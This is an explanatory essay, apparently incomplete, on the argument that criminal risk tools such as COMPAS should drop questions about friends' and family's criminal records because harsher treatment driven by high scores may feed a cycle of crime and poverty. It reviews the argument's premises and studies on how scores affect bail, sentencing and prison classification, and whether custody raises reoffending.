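# Vicious cycles of crime and poverty as a reason to leave features out of criminal risk prediction

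## What is the vicious-cycle argument against using friends' criminal records?

In many parts of the United States, judges, jail staff and parole boards consult a score that estimates how likely a person is to break the law again. Some of the questionnaires behind these scores include questions about how many of the defendant's friends have been arrested, whether a parent went to prison, and whether the neighbourhood has much crime. According to the vicious-cycle argument, the people who design the scores should leave such questions out, because a high score brings harsher treatment, which produces more of the arrests, poverty and crime that raised the score.

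### Risk assessment tools

A risk assessment tool is a questionnaire or algorithm that turns facts about a person, called features, into a score for the chance of a future event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. To build one, developers take the records of past defendants, check which had a new arrest within a set period, and weight each feature by how well it separates those people from the rest. The simple example in The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* uses two features, age and number of prior arrests, to predict rearrest within two years.

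Reoffending means committing a new crime, but no database records every crime. Developers use arrests, charges or convictions instead, so in practice a reoffending score predicts whether someone will be arrested, charged or convicted again.

The tool at the centre of this debate is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of the company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It dates from 2004, has 137 items and takes about an hour to complete, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*. Northpointe (2011) printed the formula for its violence score, though without the values of the weights:

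violence score = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × problems with work and education) + (w₅ × history of breaking the terms of release)

The company's example is a 51-year-old man with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33. His age lowers his score to 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. These scores are ranks within a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a violent crime.

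Officials consult such scores at almost every stage of a case. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home before trial or stays in jail (pretrial detention). In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer the COMPAS questionnaire as they enter jail, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers the tool's use in investigations before sentencing. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a report by the UNM Institute for Social Research on a New Mexico jail that uses the tool, lists housing and security among the decisions that accurate scores can guide. Equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) also lists probation (supervision in place of prison) and parole (supervised release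 before a sentence ends) among the tool's uses.

### The questions about friends, family and neighbourhood

The exact questions are in Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009). Defendants estimate how many of their friends or acquaintances have ever been arrested, have served time in jail or prison, belong to a gang, or take drugs regularly, choosing from none, few, half and most. A family section covers arrests of the father, mother, siblings and partner, and any time a parent spent in jail or prison. Six yes-or-no questions are about the neighbourhood, including whether it has much crime, whether it has gangs and whether drugs are easy to get there. Another section covers unpaid bills and worries about financial survival. Livingston County, New York, still used the four questions on friends in 2024, in almost the same words, in its *Interview Questions*,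 a form from Northpointe's software.

Friends' arrests probably don't affect the COMPAS risk score, though the published descriptions conflict. In 2009 Northpointe described criminal associates as one of the main factors in its general reoffending score, but its list of the score's items, on the same page, has only criminal involvement, work and education, and drug problems. The Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) also describes criminal associates as one of the four main domains. In 2018 the company, by then called equivant, objected to a critical article that had counted 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* stated that the risk assessment has six inputs, which it did not name there, and that most of the questions measure "needs", meaning problems that treatment or supervision might address.

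Information about friends' criminal records still reaches the people who make decisions. The *Sample Risk Assessment COMPAS Results* sheet shows a bar for criminal associates alongside the risk scores, and Northpointe advised its users in 2009 that a high result there may call for limits on contact with current friends. Other tools use such information more directly. In the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a rival questionnaire, a section on companions counts towards a single total.

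### The argument step by step

Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) state the argument briefly in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They studied why people consider it fair or unfair to use a given feature in a bail decision, and proposed eight properties that might matter: the feature's reliability, its relevance, its effect on privacy, whether the person can choose it, whether it causes the outcome, whether it causes a vicious cycle, whether it causes disparities between groups, and whether membership of a protected group causes the feature.

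Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used the question about friends' arrests as their example of a vicious cycle. The argument is that people whose friends have criminal records get longer prison terms, which increases the number of friends with criminal records. The researchers did not claim that this happens, but suggested that people who believe it does might call the feature unfair. Respondents who saw a cycle were somewhat less likely to call a feature fair.

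As a piece of reasoning, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Friends' criminal records raise a person's risk score.
2. A higher score brings harsher treatment, such as pretrial detention, a longer sentence, closer supervision or refusal of parole.
3. Harsher treatment raises later risk, or the recorded signs of risk, in that person or in people close by.
4. Therefore designers should leave friends' records out of the tool.

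If the first three statements are true, and the consequences described in the third affect later scores, the result is a feedback loop, in which a prediction changes the facts or data that later predictions use. Whether the first statement is true depends on how a particular tool works, and it may well be false for the COMPAS risk score. The second and third are empirical claims about how officials behave and how punishment affects people.

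The conclusion follows from the premises only if the harm outweighs whatever the feature adds to public safety, and if removing the feature would lower the scores in question. Removing it may not lower them if the tool can use a proxy, a permitted feature that carries much of the same information as the excluded one. A defendant with many arrested friends may also have an early first arrest and no job, and the tool can use those facts instead.

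The third premise can describe a wide loop or a narrow one. In the wide loop, harsher treatment makes a person riskier in one way or another. That would count against every feature that raises scores, including the defendant's own convictions, so it gives no special reason to exclude friends' records. In the narrow loop, harsher treatment increases the very thing the feature measures, so a defendant treated more harshly because of friends' records ends up with more friends who have records. The 2018 example describes a narrow loop, which is harder to establish.

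### A gap in the example

Suppose Ben, who has several friends with criminal records, has been convicted and is awaiting sentencing. Because of his risk score, the judge gives him four years instead of two. Ben's friends now have a friend with a criminal record, but they already had one when he was convicted, so the longer sentence has not given anyone a new record.

The wording of the COMPAS question widens the gap. It asks defendants how many of their friends have *ever* been arrested, so each friend counts once, from the first arrest onwards. Ben was arrested before anyone gave him a score, so later arrests would not change his friends' answers. Even a friend's first arrest may not change a defendant's answer, because the only options are none, few, half and most.

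Something further has to connect the punishment to new records. One candidate is bail, where the score is used before the verdict. If defendants in jail are more likely to plead guilty, detention will produce some convictions that would not otherwise have happened. Those convictions add to criminal records, though not to a count of arrests. Custody also affects the separate COMPAS question about friends who have served time, because a defendant who goes to jail instead of home, or to prison instead of probation, can become such a friend without any change in anybody's behaviour. For this question the 2018 example nearly works as it stands, but only when the choice is between custody and freedom, since two years and four years inside count the same.

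Prison also changes who people's friends are. Most of the people Ben meets there have records, so he can make more friends with records, and lose touch with more of his old friends, in four years than in two. In this case, the extra years can change Ben's own answer to a question about his friends' criminal records.

Or the longer sentence might make Ben more likely to reoffend after his release. If he did, his longer record would raise his later scores. His friends' answers would stay the same unless he drew someone with a clean record into crime.

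The example in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' paper differs from their definition and their survey in two smaller ways. They define the property in terms of "increasingly risky behaviors", but the example is about records, which can multiply while behaviour stays constant. The example also concerns prison terms, while the survey was about bail. They deliberately left out sentencing and parole because the role of long imprisonment raises issues of its own.

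### Four routes from punishment to risk

The third premise could be true in four different ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

On the behaviour route, detention or prison changes what the scored person does later, perhaps because they lose a job or home, or because of habits and contacts they pick up inside. Criminologists call a punishment criminogenic if it causes more crime than there would otherwise have been. Punishment could also reduce crime, by deterring people or bringing them into treatment, and then this route would not create a vicious cycle.

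In the social route, harsh treatment of one person changes the offending or the records of friends and relatives. For instance, a son may get into trouble while his father is in prison. This route usually depends on a peer effect, in which one person changes another's behaviour. Peer effects are hard to distinguish from the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. Friends who all have records may have led each other into crime, or they may have met because they were already involved in it.

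The poverty route goes through money and place. Punishment lowers a family's income or weakens a neighbourhood, and that in turn raises crime.

The recording route is different because it does not require anyone to commit more crime. A high score leads police to watch someone more closely, and they record offences they would have missed in another person, so recorded crime rises.

The behaviour route mostly adds to the defendant's own criminal history, while the poverty route mostly affects answers about money and neighbourhood. The narrow loop through friends' records depends mainly on the social route, or on police attention that spreads from one person to their friends. That makes friends' arrests a less obvious case of a vicious cycle than the 2018 example suggests. If friends really do lead one another into crime, their records are a better guide to a defendant's future, which is a reason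 to use them. But punishing one friend can then also do more damage to the rest, which is a reason to leave the records out.

### Objections that do not depend on a cycle

Critics also object to these questions for other reasons. Questions about drug use in youth may invade privacy, school grades may be irrelevant to crime, and people don't choose whether a parent has been arrested. A question about neighbourhood crime may produce worse outcomes for one racial group than for another. In the law review article *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, Karp (2023) objects to questions about peers and family on constitutional grounds and argues that they do not make predictions more accurate. Philosophers have added the idea of compounding injustice, which means treating someone worse because of the effects of a past wrong against them.

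If a court used a tool for a single day and then destroyed the tool and its data, the tool could still have invaded privacy, asked irrelevant questions, penalized defendants for a parent they didn't choose, or given Black defendants higher average scores. It could not have created a vicious cycle, because there would be no later score for the consequences to affect. Conversely, a feature could be public, accurate, freely chosen and equally common in every racial group and still be part of a cycle.

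The objection that friends' records are irrelevant conflicts with the vicious-cycle argument. Anyone who calls the records irrelevant believes that they predict little, but a cycle would make them predict well, partly because of what courts did with earlier predictions. Showing that the records predict well therefore doesn't answer the vicious-cycle argument. The objection about racial disparity is closer to that argument. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, Black defendants will report more arrested friends from the outset, and a cycle could widen the difference. But the cycle would also trap a white defendant with the same friends.

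### Where the idea comes from

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues refer to "vicious cycles of crime and poverty" and cite two works for the phrase, both about poverty rather than crime.

In *Unemployment, Poverty and Social Isolation* (2003), Duncan Gallie, Serge Paugam and Sheila Jacobs used a survey that followed households in most European Union countries from 1994 to 1996, so they could see which changes came first. Unemployment raised the risk of poverty, and poverty made it harder to get back to work, so the two formed a vicious cycle. The evidence for a social cycle was much weaker. They found no clear sign that unemployment directly causes isolation, and none of the kinds of social contact they examined had a significant effect on how soon people found work. They did not measure whether people's friends had criminal records, so the result neither supports nor undermines the idea of a vicious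 cycle through criminal friends.

Mosley and Verschoor (2005), in *Risk attitudes and the 'vicious circle of poverty'*, examined a different circle, in which poor people avoid risk, therefore do not invest, and therefore stay poor. They offered small farmers in Uganda, Ethiopia and India choices between pairs of lotteries and paid out real money on one of the choices. Risk aversion had little relationship with income. Income poverty was instead associated with a lack of assets and low returns on them. An earlier version, *Risk Attitudes in the 'Vicious Circle of Poverty'*, reported that farmers' own sense of being vulnerable was related to their risk aversion, while income and wealth were not. Risk in these experiments means a farmer's gamble on something like a new seed, which is unrelated to the risk that a court scores.

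So the two citations offer some support for the idea that poverty can sustain itself, and none for the step from punishment to crime. The general idea is much older than either. Mosley and Verschoor trace it to early development economics, where economists applied it to whole countries. Low incomes leave little to save, so there is little investment, which keeps incomes low. One of the founders they credit, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, had already applied the idea of a vicious circle to race in the United States in *An American Dilemma* (1944). He argued that white prejudice kept Black Americans poor and badly schooled, which white people then took as grounds for their prejudice. He thought the process could also run upwards, with an improvement in either white attitudes or Black Americans' conditions improving the other.

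The part of the argument about prediction comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because a rumour of failure leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton's prophecies begin as false beliefs, but a risk score need not be false at the start. Here, a self-fulfilling prediction is any prediction that comes true because people acted on it.

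The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made this charge against crime prediction in *Against Prediction* (2007). When police focus on a group because of its arrest rate, they catch more of its members, and the group's share of the prison population grows beyond its share of offenders. Officials who then look at the prison figures see a reason to focus on the group even more. Harcourt called this a ratchet. It belongs to the recording route because it works even if nobody commits an additional crime.

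The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the cycle more fully in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), two years before the example about friends' records, in her criticism of the LSI-R. A defendant from a poor neighbourhood, with friends and relatives who have been in trouble, scores high and gets a longer sentence. The defendant then spends more years among other offenders and returns to the same neighbourhood with a record that puts employers off. If the defendant commits another crime, the prediction looks correct in the data.

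## Do high risk scores bring harsher treatment, and does harsher treatment cause more crime?

Judges can ignore a high risk score, so it may not bring harsher treatment. Even when it does, that treatment may not cause more crime, since time in custody may increase, reduce or barely change a person's likelihood of offending.

### Do scores change what judges decide?

The best-known case of a judge citing a risk score is Eric Loomis's. Wisconsin prosecutors said he drove the car in a drive-by shooting, while Loomis said he drove it only afterwards. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with results from COMPAS, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its bar charts. The report included a warning that courts should not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecution asked the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them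 among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because the company keeps the tool's workings secret and the tool takes gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence on the ground that the judge had relied on independent factors. The court also required future reports of this kind to carry a written warning about the limits of the scores.

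The case shows that a judge can cite a high score when choosing between prison and probation, but not that the score affected the decision. If the justices were right about the other factors, Loomis might well have gone to prison without the score. To find out whether scores change decisions, researchers have to compare similar defendants who had different scores or no score.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studies the introduction of risk scores in Travis County, Texas. On 14 January 2013, the county went from using no research-based tool at bail hearings to scoring most of the people it booked into jail. It had not publicized the date, so people arrested in the days before and after should have been alike in everything except the score. After the change, judges granted 6.5 per cent more releases without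 a money payment and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

In a 2018 version of the paper, Sloan and colleagues estimated that detention fell by about 3 percentage points. The changes looked two to three times larger among poor defendants, who are the least able to pay bail, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish the difference. They could only guess why the effect faded. Judges and staff had training around the launch, and they may have considered the scores while they were new.

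The scores in Travis County changed decisions for a while, but on average they made judges more lenient. That average could hide harsher treatment of people with high scores. It also combines the effects of two things a tool can provide, a prediction and a recommendation about what to do with it.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of recommendations from the effect of risk predictions in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to demand money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. Lenient decisions for those groups then rose by 50 per cent relative to the high-risk group. Part of the rise occurred because the same policy required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. After accounting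 for this, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows a recommendation and the released person commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation.

In Kentucky, two defendants with almost identical predicted risks could get noticeably different treatment if one fell just inside the moderate group and the other just outside it. If a tool counted friends' records, having a couple of arrested friends could be enough to move a defendant across that cutoff.

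By 2023, courts in 27 states were using some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and at least one county in six other states used or permitted it, according to an appendix by Stevenson and Doleac. The fullest evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, which introduced a points score statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The score was supposed to identify low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison. After conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor added up points for things like age, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total fell below a cutoff, they ticked a box on the front sheet recommending an alternative to the usual jail or prison term.

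Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. In the later appendix, the gap in sentence length is about 1.75 months, in a group whose average sentence was a little under 11 months. After the tool was introduced, sentences grew by about 10 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted scores and shrank by about 7 per cent for the fifth with the lowest. Overall, judges locked up as many people as before.

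Judges also often departed from the scores, following the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44 per cent of cases. Being under 30 added 13 points to a score, more than the nine points for having been in adult jail or prison five or more times. Judges were nevertheless 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to a defendant under 23 than to an older one with the same score and recommended sentence. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, Black defendants got sentences roughly 12 per cent longer.

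In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the scores. One judge dismissed them by saying, "I also don't go to psychics." As in Texas, the effect on sentences wore off. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was widest in the first two years, and in most later years it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Texas and Virginia used tools other than COMPAS. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, examines sentencing in Broward County, Florida, using more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After the adoption, judges were much more likely to confine people rated high risk, and much less likely to confine people rated low risk, than they had been to confine comparable people before. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap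 between them widened because Black defendants had higher scores. This evidence is weaker than Virginia's because it depends on a statistical model of how judges decide, and other changes in Broward's courts over the same years could have contributed to the results.

The pretrial officers who administer the tools also depart from the scores. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes the personal, professional and organizational pressures that lead them to override recommendations.

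The second premise of the vicious-cycle argument, that a higher score brings harsher treatment, is therefore true in some courts and for some defendants. Where researchers can measure the effect well, it is modest and tends to shrink after the tool has been in use for a while.

### Two ways to find out what custody does

People who have been to prison reoffend more often than people who got probation. This is weak evidence that prison causes crime, because judges try to imprison the people most likely to reoffend. To measure prison's effect, researchers need to compare similar people who were treated differently for reasons unrelated to them.

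The judge-assignment design uses the luck of the draw. Suppose a court gives out cases by rota. Judge A detains 60 of every 100 defendants, and Judge B detains 40. Because chance decided who went before which judge, the two groups are alike at the start. Two years after their cases end, 36 of Judge A's hundred have a new arrest, against 32 of Judge B's. Twenty extra detentions have produced four extra arrests, so the effect is

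(36% − 32%) ÷ (60% − 40%) = 20 percentage points

for the twenty defendants whose detention depended on the judge. The calculation works only if the judges affect later arrests through detention and nothing else. If Judge A also imposes stricter conditions on the people who go home, the result mixes up the two. It also assumes that Judge A would detain everybody whom Judge B would detain.

The cutoff design compares people just below and just above a threshold in a score. Suppose sentencing guidelines recommend prison for anyone with 10 points or more, and judges imprison 30 of the 100 people with 9 points and 60 of the 100 people with 10. If 45 people in the first group reoffend and 42 in the second, thirty extra prison terms have led to three fewer reoffenders, so prison has lowered reoffending by 10 percentage points for those thirty people. The design assumes that a single point hardly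 matters in itself. In North Carolina, a point could depend on whether a court had dealt with two old misdemeanour charges in the same week or in consecutive weeks. The design fails if officials can move people across the threshold. Stevenson and Doleac looked for sudden changes in offenders' age, race, sex and criminal record at Virginia's cutoff and found none.

Both designs measure the effect of prison only for people on the margin, for whom the assigned judge or one more point decided whether they were locked up. They can't measure it for someone whom every judge would lock up. This limitation matters little for deciding whether to use friends' records, because a single feature changes a defendant's treatment only if the defendant is close enough to a cutoff for that feature to move them across it.

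### Time inside and time after release

Someone in prison can't burgle a house. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and it lowers crime for as long as the sentence lasts, however prison affects the person's later behaviour. So whether researchers find that prison raises reoffending depends on when they start counting. Suppose Ben, the defendant from the earlier example, serves two years. In the three years after his sentencing, he has only one year in which he could commit a crime outside, while someone on probation has all three. To see whether prison has changed Ben's behaviour, researchers have to start counting on the day he is released.

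Arrests after release and arrests since sentencing both matter to the vicious cycle. If prison makes people more likely to commit crimes, the effect appears after release. But a later risk score depends on the whole record, and time in prison also prevents new arrests. Prison could make Ben somewhat more dangerous on release and still leave him with fewer new arrests three years after sentencing than he would have had without prison.

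Custody can also raise a later score directly. The Texas tool counts earlier spells in jail, and Virginia's counted recent confinement and earlier terms in adult jail or prison. A defendant who goes to jail because of a score, and would otherwise have gone home, starts with more points the next time, even if their behaviour has not changed. This is the most direct feedback loop in the evidence on courts, and it runs through the defendant's own history, not friends' records.

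### Prison after conviction

*Does Incarceration Increase Crime?* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2019) applied the cutoff design to two decades of records from North Carolina, where sentencing guidelines become abruptly harsher at certain criminal-history scores. A year in custody lowered the chance of a new offence within three years of conviction by 9.5 percentage points, or 22 per cent. New assaults fell by 38 per cent, property offences by 24 per cent and drug offences by 20 per cent.

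Much of this was incapacitation. From three to eight years after sentencing, people who had gone to prison and people who had got probation offended at the same monthly rate. When Rose and Shem-Tov counted from the day each person was free to offend, a year in custody lowered reoffending over three years by 19 per cent on one measure and by 1 per cent on another. They then used a statistical model to separate prison's effect on behaviour from the effects of ageing and of being released in a different year. In the model, a year in prison lowered reoffending after release by 7 to 22 per cent, though the size of the reduction depends on the model's assumptions. Nearly all the benefit came from the first year. None of their estimates showed that prison made people more likely to offend.

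Virginia's cutoff is a closer test of the vicious-cycle argument, because a risk score set the treatment. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the cutoff, who got more custody because of their scores, were 8 percentage points less likely than people just below it to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven years.

These figures need some caution. They count from sentencing, so they include time behind bars. Being above the line raised the chance of custody by only about 6 percentage points, so part of an 8-point drop in new charges must come from longer sentences or chance. Stevenson and Doleac also found no statistically significant effect on new convictions. The Virginia evidence doesn't rule out some increase in crime after release, but an increase large enough to outweigh the crime prevented by confinement should have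 shown up within seven years, and it didn't.

Rose and Shem-Tov compare their results with two studies that used the judge-assignment design, which disagree with theirs in opposite directions. In Norway, Bhuller and colleagues found that prison substantially reduced new offences from 25 months after conviction, by which time the original sentence no longer affected who was locked up. Rose and Shem-Tov ran the same test on North Carolina and found no effect. In Harris County, Texas, Mueller-Smith found that prison prevented a moderate amount of crime during the sentence but caused a great deal afterwards, so that people who had been imprisoned committed more crimes overall, and more serious ones.

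The findings may differ partly because prisons differ. Studies that find a fall in reoffending mostly come from places where prisons put effort into rehabilitation, such as Norway, while studies that find a rise mostly come from places where they don't. The people whose punishment changes also differ between studies. Rose and Shem-Tov mention a study of drunk drivers by Estelle and Phillips, in which harsher sentences reduced reoffending when the comparison was based on sentencing guidelines, but not when it was based on which judge a driver was assigned. The guidelines and the judges had changed the punishment of different drivers.

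The alternative to prison matters too, since prison may look good compared with neglectful probation and bad compared with a decent treatment programme. The measure of reoffending can also mislead, because some studies count returns to prison, and people on parole can be sent back for breaking a rule without committing a crime.

Most of the studies that use judges or cutoffs find that prison after conviction makes little difference to whether people reoffend. Loeffler and Nagin, in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*, noted that many more credible estimates had become available and had hardly changed this conclusion. A meta-analysis of 116 studies, many with less rigorous designs, found that custody has no effect on reoffending or increases it slightly, compared with probation and similar penalties.

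This counts against the idea that prison reforms people, but it also weakens the vicious-cycle argument. If a longer sentence leaves later offending roughly unchanged, then a higher risk score based on friends' records would not lead to more crime through sentencing, at least for the typical defendant, though it may in places like Harris County.

### Detention before trial

The findings on pretrial detention are more consistent. Most studies find that people jailed while awaiting trial reoffend more afterwards than similar people who were released. Loeffler and Nagin described the evidence of adverse effects as emerging.

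There are good reasons to expect the two kinds of custody to differ. People in pretrial detention have not been convicted, and many would otherwise be at work. Someone can lose a job or a flat after a few days in jail, and the effect on their income is part of the poverty route. The stay is usually too short for any rehabilitation, and it prevents crime only for days or weeks.

Detention before trial also makes conviction more likely. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson 2016) compared defendants assigned to stricter and more lenient bail magistrates and found that detention raised the chance of conviction by 13 per cent, because some people pleaded guilty who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. On average, detention also added almost five months to jail or prison sentences and $128 to court fees. The effects seemed largest for people on their first or second arrest.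 If a risk tool counts past convictions, these guilty pleas raise the defendants' scores at their next arrest.

Detention does prevent some crime while it lasts. In Travis County, where the scores led to more releases, Sloan and colleagues found no rise in violent crime before trial and weak evidence of a rise in non-violent crime. When Kentucky began automatically releasing people arrested for minor offences without bail, total hours in detention fell by 43 per cent. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rate of rearrest before trial rose by 0.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. At this level of risk, then, the crime that detention prevents does little to offset the harm it causes later.

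### When a score chooses the prison

In the studies so far, judges decided how to act on the score. In prison systems, staff give each new prisoner a classification score meant to predict trouble inside, and that score largely determines whether the person goes to a minimum-security camp or somewhere with more guards and walls. If harsher conditions make people more likely to reoffend, a high score can lead to more crime through the behaviour route with hardly any human judgement involved.

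In *Does Prison Harden Inmates?* (2006), Chen and Shapiro used the cutoffs in the US federal prison system, where a small difference in score moves a prisoner up a security level. They reported that harsher conditions led to significantly more crime after release. The journal version, *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (2007), made a weaker claim, which is safer given the small samples. It found that prisoners in higher security were no less likely to reoffend than those in minimum security, and that "if anything" the estimates pointed to more crime.

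Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on 561 male prisoners in California whose classification scores put them at the same risk of misconduct. The prison system randomly assigned about half of them to the medium-to-high security prisons that matched their scores and the rest to the lowest security level (Camp and Gaes 2005, *Criminogenic Effects of the Prison Environment on Inmate Behavior*). Gaes and Camp (2009), in *Unintended Consequences*, followed the men after release and found that those from the higher-security prisons returned to prison at a rate 31 per cent higher than the others.

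Because the assignment was random, the men's characters can't explain the gap. All of them went to prison, so time locked up is much less of a complication than in a comparison between custody and freedom. The main weakness is that the outcome is return to prison, which can follow from a broken parole rule as well as from a new crime. Still, this is the closest the literature comes to directly demonstrating the third premise. Prison staff placed men according to a prediction of bad behaviour, and the placement itself made them more likely to come back.

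A prisoner who returns to prison has a longer record and may get a higher classification score, which can send him to a high-security prison again. Friends' records could start such a loop only if the prison system counts them when it classifies people.

### Where in a case the two steps meet

The evidence that scores change treatment and the evidence that treatment raises reoffending tend to be strong at different stages of a case.

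At sentencing, risk scores lead to more custody for people above a cutoff. But most research finds that prison after conviction has little effect on later offending, and in Virginia, where the same researchers examined both questions, people above the cutoff had fewer new charges. The claim that high scores at sentencing cause more crime through harsher treatment is therefore poorly supported, except perhaps in jurisdictions with especially damaging prisons.

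At bail, the harm from detention is fairly well established, but it is less certain that high scores bring harsher treatment. A dispute about one feature, such as the question about friends, requires comparing the tool with that feature to the same tool without it. Judges in Texas and Kentucky became more lenient overall when scores or recommendations were introduced, contrary to what the argument predicts, but that finding compares having the tool with having no tool. On the relevant comparison, the Kentucky evidence supports the argument, because a defendant whom a feature pushed from moderate to high risk would lose a lenient recommendation that judges often followed. The behaviour route is therefore plausible at bail, as long as the feature counts towards the score and the score comes with a recommendation.

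The average effect would still be small, because it is the product of the two steps' effects. Suppose using a feature leads to the detention of 3 more defendants in every 100, and detention raises the chance of a later arrest by 20 percentage points, as in the invented example of the two judges. The feature then adds 6 arrested people per 1,000 defendants. The average doesn't show that the added risk is the full 20 points for each defendant detained because of the feature.

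The evidence for the two steps fits together best in prison security classification, where the score sets the treatment almost automatically and the one randomized experiment found that the treatment did harm. But this evidence is thin, and the scores are for misconduct in prison. None of these studies isolates the effect of friends' records at any stage, and the tools in Texas and Virginia did not ask about them. The argument that using friends' records leads to more crime by changing how people behave is therefore an inference from what happened to people whose scores passed a cutoff because of other features.

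## Does punishing one person raise the risk of friends and family?

The example about friends' records works only if punishing one person adds to other people's records or changes who that person's friends are. Research on how custody affects defendants can't settle these questions. Settling them requires tracking the people around each defendant, and researchers who have done so disagree about whether punishment spreads crime or reduces it.

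### Why friends tend to have similar records

Besides influence and the tendency of similar people to associate, two other factors likely help explain why people with criminal records often have friends with records. The friends may have grown up with the same bad schools and shortage of jobs. Or the police may watch the whole group, so that everyone in it gets arrested for things other young people do unnoticed.

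A friend's arrest can help predict a defendant's arrest whether the reason is influence between friends, police attention, or people already involved in crime becoming friends. But the vicious-cycle argument applies only if the reason is influence or police attention. If Ben and his friends became friends only because they were all already involved in crime, a longer sentence for Ben would not make the others any riskier.

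There is good evidence both that people choose partners like themselves and that partners influence each other. Mertz (2022), in *The Market for Crime*, used Danish registers to find people convicted together of the same crime. These partners were much more likely than random pairs to share a sex, country of origin and municipality, and to be similar in age. People can't influence each other's age or country of birth, so those similarities must come from how partners meet.

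Mertz cites a study by Dustmann and Landersø as evidence that one person's crime can influence other people's. Among young men who had just become fathers, those with a son had fewer convictions in the following years than those with a daughter, and other young men in the same neighbourhood then had fewer convictions too. Since a baby's sex is a matter of chance, the neighbours seem to have been responding to the change in the fathers.

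### What happens to a boy's friends after an arrest

The most direct evidence that punishment raises the feature itself comes from *Criminogenic or Criminalized?* (Prins, 2019), which used data on 503 boys from before their first arrest onwards. The boys came from public schools in Pittsburgh, and researchers followed them from age 7 to 28, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?* In each round of the survey, the boys described their attitudes to things like stealing, fighting and selling drugs, how often they had done them, and how many of their friends did. Prins found that after an arrest or conviction, boys had more antisocial attitudes, behaved worse and had more delinquent friends.

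Boys who get arrested already differ from other boys before any arrest, and Prins adjusted for this in two ways. The first gave more weight to boys whose arrest, or lack of one, was surprising given their family, school results, mental health and neighbourhood, so that boys with and without an arrest had similar backgrounds. The second compared each boy with himself at different ages, which removes the influence of anything about him that never changes.

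Neither method fully accounts for things that change over time. If a 14-year-old falls in with a new crowd in the spring, gets arrested in the summer and reports delinquent friends in the autumn, the arrest can look like the cause of the friendships. The boys may also have guessed at their friends' conduct, and an arrest may have changed what they noticed or were willing to admit.

The result doesn't show whether the boys' old friends got worse or the boys found new ones. This makes no difference to a boy's own next risk assessment, because a question about friends would pick up either change. Prins concluded that predictors of reoffending partly reflect earlier contact with the justice system, and therefore advised against uncritically extending risk assessment tools from probation and parole to policing, bail and sentencing.

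### The Norwegian network study

The largest estimate of how prison affects other people is in the opposite direction. In *Incarceration Spillovers in Criminal and Family Networks*, Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2018) combined Norway's records of criminal charges, court cases and prison terms. They linked people whom prosecutors had charged together in an earlier case, then extended these networks to co-offenders of co-offenders and one step beyond that. To find associates who were probably still in touch, they kept only links less than three years old between people living within five miles of each other. They left out co-defendants in the current case because the same judge would have sentenced them too.

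Norwegian law requires courts to assign most cases to judges at random, so Bhuller and colleagues could use the judge-assignment design. They looked at later charges against both the defendant and the defendant's associates. A judge near the strict end of the range imprisoned about 54 per cent of defendants, and one near the lenient end about 37 per cent.

Drawing a judge who was 10 percentage points stricter raised a defendant's chance of prison by 3.84 points. It also lowered each associate's chance of a new charge over the next four years by 1.96 points. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of prison itself:

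−1.96 ÷ 3.84 = −0.51

When a defendant whose sentence depended on the judge went to prison, each associate became 51 percentage points less likely to face a new charge within four years. On average, about 74 per cent of associates faced one in that time. The same calculation gives a drop of 32 percentage points for defendants' younger brothers.

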